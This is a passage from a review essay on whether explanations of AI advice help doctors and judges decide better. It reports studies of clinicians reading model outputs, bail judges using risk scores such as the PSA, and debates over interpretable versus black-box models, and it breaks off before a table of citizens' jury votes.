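The doctors had a harder task, which was to look at photographs of many skin diseases and type in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, and AI suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations raised their accuracy least. Xu and colleagues also report that experienced doctors were good at resisting wrong advice.

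The task may partly explain that resilience. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has far less accuracy to lose than a layperson who judges about 70% of moles correctly. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable. In both groups, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own did worse when the AI was wrong.

### Radiologists who read the model's reasoning

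*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with specialists. In the study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

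Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Those who saw the list of five were only 2.5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes. Their figures show an advantage over the list but not over the short answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, 30.6% if they had seen the short answer, and 80.0% if they had seen the list. A list of five diagnoses may look complete, so readers stop considering others.

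Some of the gain also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to about 80%. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in a statistical model, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the benefit of the reasoning was no longer statistically significant. The trial is good evidence for asking a language model to reason, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning makes radiologists more critical.

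### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They tested how well 44 doctors resisted a language model's mistakes after completing a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

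Bihorac describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that did not appear in the doctors' notes.

Other doctors, who didn't know who had received which advice, scored the possible diagnoses in each answer, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

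These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would mean an average loss of about 23 points on the flawed cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

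The trial shows that written advice can mislead trained doctors even when they are free to ignore it and take an average of more than 12 minutes per case. It doesn't show that explanations caused the harm, since no group saw a diagnosis without one, or whether the course helped, since everybody took it. Written explanations can also include invented test results, like the muscle test here, which a heat map can't do even when it highlights the wrong part of a scan.

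### Logic problems and visual puzzles

Experiments outside medicine help show when written explanations are useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with a simple list of probabilities. The participants were university science and engineering students, who were paid for each correct answer.

Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They all saw an AI's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. The table's middle column counts only students who rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

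| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 students, but this group's lead over every other group was far too large to be explained by chance. The model's probabilities were a poor warning of mistakes because it often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

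The advantage disappeared on visual puzzles in which a person works out which shape completes a pattern. Of 100 students, those who worked alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant difference between answers shown alone and answers shown with written explanations, heat maps or probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students found the right answer 37.5% of the time with probabilities and 16.2% of the time with written explanations, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

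A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. The students solved a puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their minds each time. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence hardly changed. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate, with accuracy at 48.8%.

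Explanations can raise a measure of appropriate reliance mostly by persuading people to follow advice, whether or not it is correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from AI systems that combine several kinds of data. The explanations raised the paper's overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%, but they overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, so they were no better at catching errors. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

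### Liking an explanation

Many studies ask doctors which explanations they prefer. Preferences are easier to measure than whether doctors decide better, but the explanations doctors prefer may not be the ones that improve their decisions. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study in which doctors and stand-ins for patients judged explanations of AI diagnoses. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the doctors with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "with a normal white cell count, the model would not have predicted an infection."

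Knowing which explanations satisfy which users helps a company decide what to show to whom. A patient may also deserve an explanation they can understand, whether or not it improves the diagnosis. But satisfaction doesn't show whether a doctor would catch a wrong prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students gave written explanations 3.95 out of 5 for trust, although they recovered from the AI's errors least often with those explanations. In the radiology trial, participants found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

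Doctors also want different things from an explanation than developers do. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on the output. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for assessing how far a cancer had spread. They said they would be more likely to adopt a tool with any sort of explanation than one with none, but many felt that the more detailed explanations were not worth the effort.

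### Why the results differ

The trials used different models, tasks and participants, so no single cause can explain all the differences in their results. The clearest pattern is that results varied with whether readers could check the explanation. A student can test each step of a logical argument against the question, and a doctor can check the marked spot on a brain scan for blood. But a layperson can't tell whether a mole's unevenness is dangerous, and a doctor can't check why a highlighted rib should matter in pneumonia. An explanation can still make the advice more convincing when the reader has no way to check it.

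This is discouraging for the risk models that courts and hospitals use. Nearly all of these trials concern diagnosis, where the disease is already present and may have left visible signs. If a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a month, and a SHAP chart attributes 12 percentage points of that to age, the doctor can confirm the patient's age but can't check at the bedside whether 12 points is the right amount. The doctor can judge whether a factor should raise or lower the risk, which would expose the asthma error in the pneumonia models, but can't judge much else.

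Doctors with more expertise can check more, but they also have less to gain, as the neurosurgeons' results suggest. Specialists may need an explanation mainly to persuade them to accept good advice, while beginners need one that stops them from accepting bad advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found that individual clinicians also varied in trust, reliance and performance when they estimated the age of a fetus from images with an AI's help.

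Time also limits what explanations can do. Annotated advice did not significantly reduce the time people took to read brain scans, since they still had to inspect what the annotations marked. Busy doctors may save effort by reading explanations selectively. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would open the explanation only if the AI's estimate disagreed with their own impression. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would not reveal cases in which the doctor and the model made the same mistake.

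Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's might protect them from its errors, as the skin experiments suggest. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Both findings would make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. In that case, a hospital would need to know how often the model is wrong about the patients in question before deciding whether doctors or the AI should go first.

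### Explanations by region

None of these trials gave doctors a regional explanation. Heat maps, annotations and written reasons all concern one patient at a time. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone in one X-ray has to guess whether the model relies on that bone in other X-rays too. Participants also had little chance to learn this from experience, because they saw between six and 50 cases each. Someone who has seen two or three patients over 80 can't tell that a model is unreliable for that age group.

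A regional explanation could describe the problem directly. If a biased model diagnosed pneumonia in most patients over 80 regardless of how their lungs looked, the doctor could read that in one sentence instead of having to interpret a picture. This seems more likely to work than a heat map, though heat maps once seemed plausible too.

Testing this would take only a small change to Jabbour and colleagues' design. One group of doctors could see the biased predictions alone, another could see them with heat maps, and a third with the sentence about patients over 80. The study would need enough patients both over and under 80. If the sentence worked, doctors would reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses in older patients and still accept its correct ones in younger patients. If they stopped trusting the model for everyone, the sentence would have reduced over-reliance for older patients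 but caused under-reliance for younger ones.

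## What do judges do with risk scores, and would explanations change it?

Most of the evidence on doctors comes from experiments with written cases or stored scans, while the evidence on judges comes mainly from real hearings, because courts record whom they release and what happens next. Nearly all the evidence on judges is about risk scores without explanations. It is still relevant because an explanation can help only if better predictions would improve bail decisions and judges take notice of those predictions.

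### How much could better predictions help?

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. They trained boosted trees on past cases and simulated letting the algorithm make the decisions. It could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released missed court.

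The researchers couldn't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used differences in how often judges release people. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The algorithm picks the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are on record because the lenient judge released them. If 90 of them missed court, compared with 110 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

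This method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did. The two headline figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them for good reasons that aren't in the records, the true gains would be smaller.

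Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. For example, a defendant's manner in the courtroom might sway a judge even though it doesn't help predict whether the defendant will return to court. The economist Ashesh Rambachan more cautiously estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News.

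These studies compare judges with an algorithm that would replace them, but American courts have given judges a score and let them decide what to do with it.

### Kentucky, Texas and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020), citing research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found only a small increase in the number of people who actually left jail, and missed court dates and new crimes also rose.

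Albright, an economist, separated the effect of Kentucky's risk scores from the effect of the recommendations attached to them. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official tool advised release. A judge who follows a score for this reason has little use for an explanation of how it works.

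The effect faded even faster in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases just before and just after the change. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but for no more than two months.

Virginia uses risk assessment in sentencing, where judges may also consider factors other than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that there was no detectable improvement in public safety or drop in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

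Stevenson and Doleac attribute the lack of improvement partly to judges' leniency toward young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who does this may already understand that the score adds points for youth, so explaining it would not change the sentence, and perhaps shouldn't.

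### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Before-and-after comparisons can confuse the effect of a score with that of other changes in the courts. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomising which cases came with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the published nine-feature score. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered each case as it arrived, which effectively split the cases into two groups at random. Commissioners, the court officials who set bail, received the scores and a recommendation for only one group. They could release a defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or require cash bail.

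The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed them for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores influenced decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner didn't. Bail of $500 or less replaced most of the missing signature bonds.

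There was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with scores and 27% of cases without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. The first is that the PSA was bad at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. It did better in the New Mexico courts that Severson and colleagues studied, so a score that works in one place may fail in another. The second reason is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that the commissioner's decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. If that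 is right, even a perfect score with a perfect explanation could have changed the behaviour of only that 5%.

A risk score can't identify those 50, because it estimates only what a defendant will do if released without bail. *Triage Score* proposes scores that also account for what the defendant would do if bail were set. They would show whether bail would prevent a defendant's next crime, fail to prevent it, or make the defendant more likely to offend.

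### Were the decisions more accurate?

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial to count errors by judges (the paper's term for the commissioners). An error was either a signature bond for someone who went on to offend or cash bail for someone who wouldn't have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups.

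Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without scores, judges give signature bonds to 570 people who behave well and 180 who offend. With scores, they give them to 570 who behave well and 170 who offend. Because defendants are assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each group, n, would behave well on a signature bond. Judges therefore impose unnecessary bail on about n − 570 people in each group. Whatever n is, judges with scores make ten fewer errors, because they give signature bonds to ten fewer people who offend.

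In the real data, the scores made no significant difference to the number of errors. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judges' own decisions.

The Dane County result favors judges over the algorithm, but it isn't directly comparable to the New York result, which favored the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same rate of jailing. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges who hadn't seen the PSA required it for 25%. A tool that recommends bail more often will usually make more unnecessary bail recommendations, even if it ranks defendants well. The county chose the cut-off through its own table for turning scores into recommendations, so some of the extra errors may come from the table rather than the score.

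Which system is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges were clearly preferable to the PSA alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive.

### How often judges override a recommendation

The table shows how often judges departed from a recommendation they had seen. The Wisconsin figures come from counts in a longer version of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), and the Utah figures come from the trial in *Triage Score*. The third court is in a large mid-Atlantic city that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does not name.

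| Court | Harsher than a recommendation to release | More lenient than a harsher recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 11% | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Four counties in Utah | 72% | 16% |

In Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city, judges mostly accepted advice to release and rejected about half of the advice to be strict. Utah's judges did the reverse. They required cash bail for 72% of the defendants recommended for release without it, compared with 80% among judges who hadn't seen the recommendation. Wisconsin and Utah both use the PSA, so the score alone can't explain the difference.

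The mid-Atlantic study is the most detailed test of whether overrides improve decisions. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020, in a city that used its own points score and assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

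An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. About 10% of judges beat the score, and judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so their success was not just luck.

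Angelova and colleagues also tested boosted trees of the kind used in New York. These would have lowered the misconduct rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with the city's points score. The city therefore lost about six times as much accuracy from judges' overrides as from using a simple score instead of a black box.

### Do judges override where the score is weak?

Overrides are a test of whether judges know how a model performs for different kinds of case. A judge who knows where the model is weak should override it only there. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 85% of defendants charged with theft but only 55% of those charged with domestic violence. Reversing its predictions for 100 randomly chosen theft defendants would correct about 15 errors and create about 85 new ones. Doing the same for 100 domestic violence defendants would correct about 45 and create about 55. A judge with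 a little useful extra information could therefore do better than the model in domestic violence cases, but would need a lot of it to do so in theft cases.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the good judges did no better on this test than the others. Both groups overrode the score about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded features. The good judges seem to have made better use of facts that the score didn't include. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

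This is reason to doubt that explaining the model would have made weak judges good. However, the city's score had few weak regions for judges to find, since boosted trees with the same features did only slightly better. Knowing a model's weak regions might matter more when the model is worse. The study also couldn't show how judges would react to being told about the score's weak regions, because none of them were told.

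Both groups may have counted some facts twice. Among defendants with the same detailed score, judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those who were on probation or parole, although the score already accounted for this. The extra weight could be justified if the score gave probation too few points, but the judges' overall results make that hard to believe.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule for when judges should see or follow the PSA. The best rule they found was to use it only for defendants who had a violence flag and fairly high risk scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. A judge could remember that rule, but showing the PSA only in those cases would have prevented just one error per 100 defendants, compared with never showing it.

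Judges may also override a score for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and likewise found that they used the scores strategically.

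### A published score that judges may not study

The PSA is about as easy to understand as a risk score can be, so its weak effects in Wisconsin show that an understandable score doesn't guarantee better decisions.

One reply is that judges see only a number and seldom study the rules behind it, so the trials didn't test what happens when judges understand the published formula. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. In the study, eight state judges who regularly used the PSA thought aloud while deciding invented cases. One judge objected that a defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history had a score of 2 for new arrests instead of 1. The score was probably higher because the PSA adds points for youth, which the judge evidently didn't know or had forgotten. A note such as "two points for being under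 23" would have cleared this up.

Other judges in the study paid little attention to the scores but closely read the nine facts behind them. One called the box of risk factors the most important part of the page. These judges weighed for themselves the same facts the score is supposed to weigh for them. Another accepted the recommendation when the risk was very low or very high and looked at the individual factors only in between. A third said the PSA was "totally not valid for domestic violence cases". The judge offered no figures, but a court could check a claim like this, about one type of case, against its records.

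The reply is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, where judges had been trained in how the points worked, had a list of every factor, and usually decided from the printed report before the hearing began. Most still did worse than the score. They may not have understood it despite the training, since nobody tested whether they could work out a score themselves.

### Explanations shown to sitting judges

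Yacoby and colleagues then showed the same eight judges counterfactual explanations, such as "with one fewer missed court date, the tool would have recommended less supervision." These were meant to help judges see how easily a recommendation changed and decide how much to trust it.

The judges first took the changes listed in the explanations as facts. Several thought the defendant had one missed date instead of two, or a new pending charge, and began to adjust their decisions. One asked what the pending charge was. When an explanation listed changes in both directions, the judges asked which one was true. In a real court, this mistake could put someone in jail because of a charge that doesn't exist.

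Once the judges understood that the changes described in the explanations were hypothetical, they ignored them. One judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they still didn't change their decisions.

Yacoby and colleagues think the explanations clashed with legal training. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, such as whether a victim would have escaped injury if a driver had slowed down, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. One judge did see possible uses for the explanations. If a small change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive. The judge could also imagine using an explanation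 at a hearing where lawyers had shown that an old missed court date no longer meant much.

The study included only eight judges, who decided invented cases on a video call, but their reactions were very consistent and give strong reason to be wary of this format. The study provides less evidence about other kinds of explanation. A regional statement such as "for defendants under 23 with no record, most of the score comes from age" describes the defendant as they are, so a judge would be less likely to mistake it for a change in the facts. A judge might also find an error rate for similar defendants easier to use, because it bears directly on whether to trust the recommendation.

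Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen in which explanations did not help lay people judge the quality of a risk score's advice. In the same line of research, lay people were more likely to raise their risk estimates in response to a score when the defendant was Black. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study did react to explanations, but they were deciding whether to trust a bail model in general, not what to do with a defendant.

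The field studies compared judges who had a score with judges who didn't, or judges' decisions with the score itself. None of them gave some judges a score and others the same score with an explanation, so they don't show whether an explanation would improve real bail decisions. A court that already uses the PSA could test this by adding a one-line explanation to a random half of its reports. The trial would have to last more than a few months, given how quickly the effects faded in Texas.

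### Language models in the judge's place

A language model could give a judge a recommendation with reasons in ordinary English. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested part of this idea on the Dane County cases. They gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the facts the PSA uses, then asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice in detail. Its choices were harsher than the judges' and would have imposed unnecessary bail on substantially more people, in every group by race and sex.

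Llama 3 is far behind current models and had only a short list of facts to work with, so the result is a poor guide to what a newer model could do with a full case file. The researchers also evaluated only its decisions and did not show its explanations to judges. The closest evidence on how professionals react to a language model's reasons comes from medicine. Radiologists benefited from reading them, but doctors in Pakistan did worse when the advice contained planted errors. Judges may find such reasons harder to check than radiologists do, because judges have no scan to compare them with.

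## Is proven accuracy enough without an explanation?

Explanations have so far helped judges little, and have helped doctors with only some tasks. A hospital might reasonably skip them and rely on thorough testing of its model. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

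London thinks medicine should trust test results more than theories, because its theories are so often wrong. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory predicted this would stop the cancer coming back, but trials eventually proved the theory false. A convincing account of how a model works could mislead a hospital in the same way. And if the hospital picks a less accurate model because it is simpler, some patients will get wrong diagnoses that the more accurate one would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get some benefit in return.

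London argues that a good accuracy figure isn't enough to justify trusting a model, and wants developers to name the exact task it is for, test it on data from several places, run trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the mistake with the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have been using it to decide who needs hospital care when nobody had tested it for that task.

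Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations. They don't object to interpretable models, but they think that explaining a black box afterwards gives doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how it works. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. One product often contains several black boxes, so an investigator tracing a mistake may also have to piece together partial explanations of them. Instead of requiring explanations, Babic and colleagues would have regulators ask for clinical trials of the riskier devices. They would also let doctors try different inputs to see how the output changes.

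*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate the black-box model, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how it behaves and justify how they use its advice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that science relies on approximations too. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, yet it explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects an explanation just for being approximate, but engineers know at what pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, and doctors seldom know for which patients a post-hoc explanation fails.

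### What testing can miss

The comparison with drugs holds only if the models are well tested. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices on the American market were cleared after their makers showed "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Hatherley and colleagues add that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, since that depends on what they and their doctors do with it. If doctors distrust a black box and ignore it, patients may do better with a less accurate model that doctors will use.

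A dangerous model can also pass a trial. Suppose 2,000 pneumonia patients join a trial, and doctors follow the faulty pneumonia model for half of them. Each half includes 50 people with asthma. Under usual care, two or three of the 50 die, but when doctors follow the model and send them home, ten do. If 100 of the 1,000 patients under usual care die, and the model makes no difference to anyone without asthma, about 107 die in the other half. Chance could easily produce that gap. To find the problem, the researchers would have to compare the asthma patients separately, and by then several would have died because doctors followed the model. Someone who could read the model might have found the problem before the trial began.

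Trials also leave people out. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman write that guidelines and trials "skew toward the populations studied", and many patients have several illnesses at once or want something other than what the trial measured. Models also depend on how a hospital keeps its records. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) warn in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may not work at a hospital with different patients.

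When a patient is unlike those in a drug's trials, doctors rely on what they know about how the drug works. If the kidneys clear the drug, for instance, doctors give a lower dose to someone with kidney failure. Partial knowledge of a mechanism is therefore useful even for drugs that have passed every test, and it should be useful for models too. A doctor who knows that a model relies heavily on one blood test will be careful with its predictions for patients whose medicines distort that test.

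*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* contrasts tablets, which anyone can swallow, with X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because the machines can fail in ways that an operator has to recognise. A risk model seems closer to the X-ray machine, since a doctor has to interpret each result. But an operator's training covers what the machine does badly and which settings are dangerous, and need not include the physics of every component. The comparison therefore supports telling doctors how a model behaves for different kinds of patient more than it supports explaining fully how the model works.

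When a prediction is wrong, an interpretable model makes the cause easier to trace. If a points score rated a patient low risk because a nurse typed an age of 27 instead of 72, anyone can find the mistake and see how many points it took off the score. With a black box, the hospital can still check whether the typing error mattered by correcting the age and running the model again. But if every entry was right and the model itself was wrong, a black box's error is much harder to trace. A surrogate, a simpler model used to explain the black box, may point to a feature that the black box never used.

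### Why a defendant may be owed more than a patient

A patient usually wants the same thing as the doctor and can refuse treatment, while a defendant can't refuse jail. Courts also can't test a model as thoroughly as hospitals can, because nobody sees whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies jail.

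Defendants can use the reasons for a score to challenge it. The 22-year-old whose Public Safety Assessment came to four points for missing court got two of them for one missed hearing. If the defence lawyer can prove that the client was in jail elsewhere that day, the missed hearing doesn't count and the total falls to two. If the scoring method were secret, the lawyer could still get the record corrected, but wouldn't know whether the hearing was worth disputing or whether the new score was right.

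One could object that human judges don't fully explain themselves either. Hatherley and colleagues quote researchers who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes demands for explainable AI as a possible double standard, since doctors admit patients to intensive care partly on intuition. New York's bail judges seem to have reacted to things that didn't predict whether defendants would return to court, and presumably few of them said so at the hearing.

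The objection is right about psychology, but a judge's reasons also let a higher court check the decision. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. Suppose a judge is really reacting to a defendant's sullen manner but gives three missed hearings as the reason for jail. A higher court can check whether the defendant missed them and whether the law allows detention on that ground. If either answer is no, the decision does not stand, whatever the judge was thinking.

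Disproving a post-hoc explanation may not change the score it is meant to explain. If a surrogate model's rule uses missed hearings and the defendant proves that there were none, the black box's score may stay the same, because the surrogate didn't produce it. This is a stronger reason for courts to use interpretable models than any claim that human judges are transparent.

Some medical decisions resemble a court's. Babic and colleagues would require an interpretable model for deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, even at some loss of accuracy. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) also argues that fair procedure demands explanations when doctors ration care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses disputes over ending treatment. These disputes often arise because families aren't told whether the reason for stopping is that treatment can't work or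 that someone else needs the bed, and a more accurate forecast of death wouldn't explain this.

Ordinary patients may be owed reasons too. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs on health outcomes, but notes that medicine has moved from doctors deciding for patients to patients deciding for themselves. A patient choosing between surgery and waiting needs to know the likely results of each and why the doctor recommends one. The doctor can often give those reasons without knowing how a scan-reading network works, just as doctors discuss lithium without knowing its mechanism.

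### What two citizens' juries chose

In February 2019, two groups of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should be explainable even if this made them less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The organisers chose participants to resemble the population of England, paid them £500 each, and had them question experts who argued for each side.

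The jurors then chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. The systems were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate, according to the *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The 85% accurate system could show which features mattered but not how they mattered. The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors.

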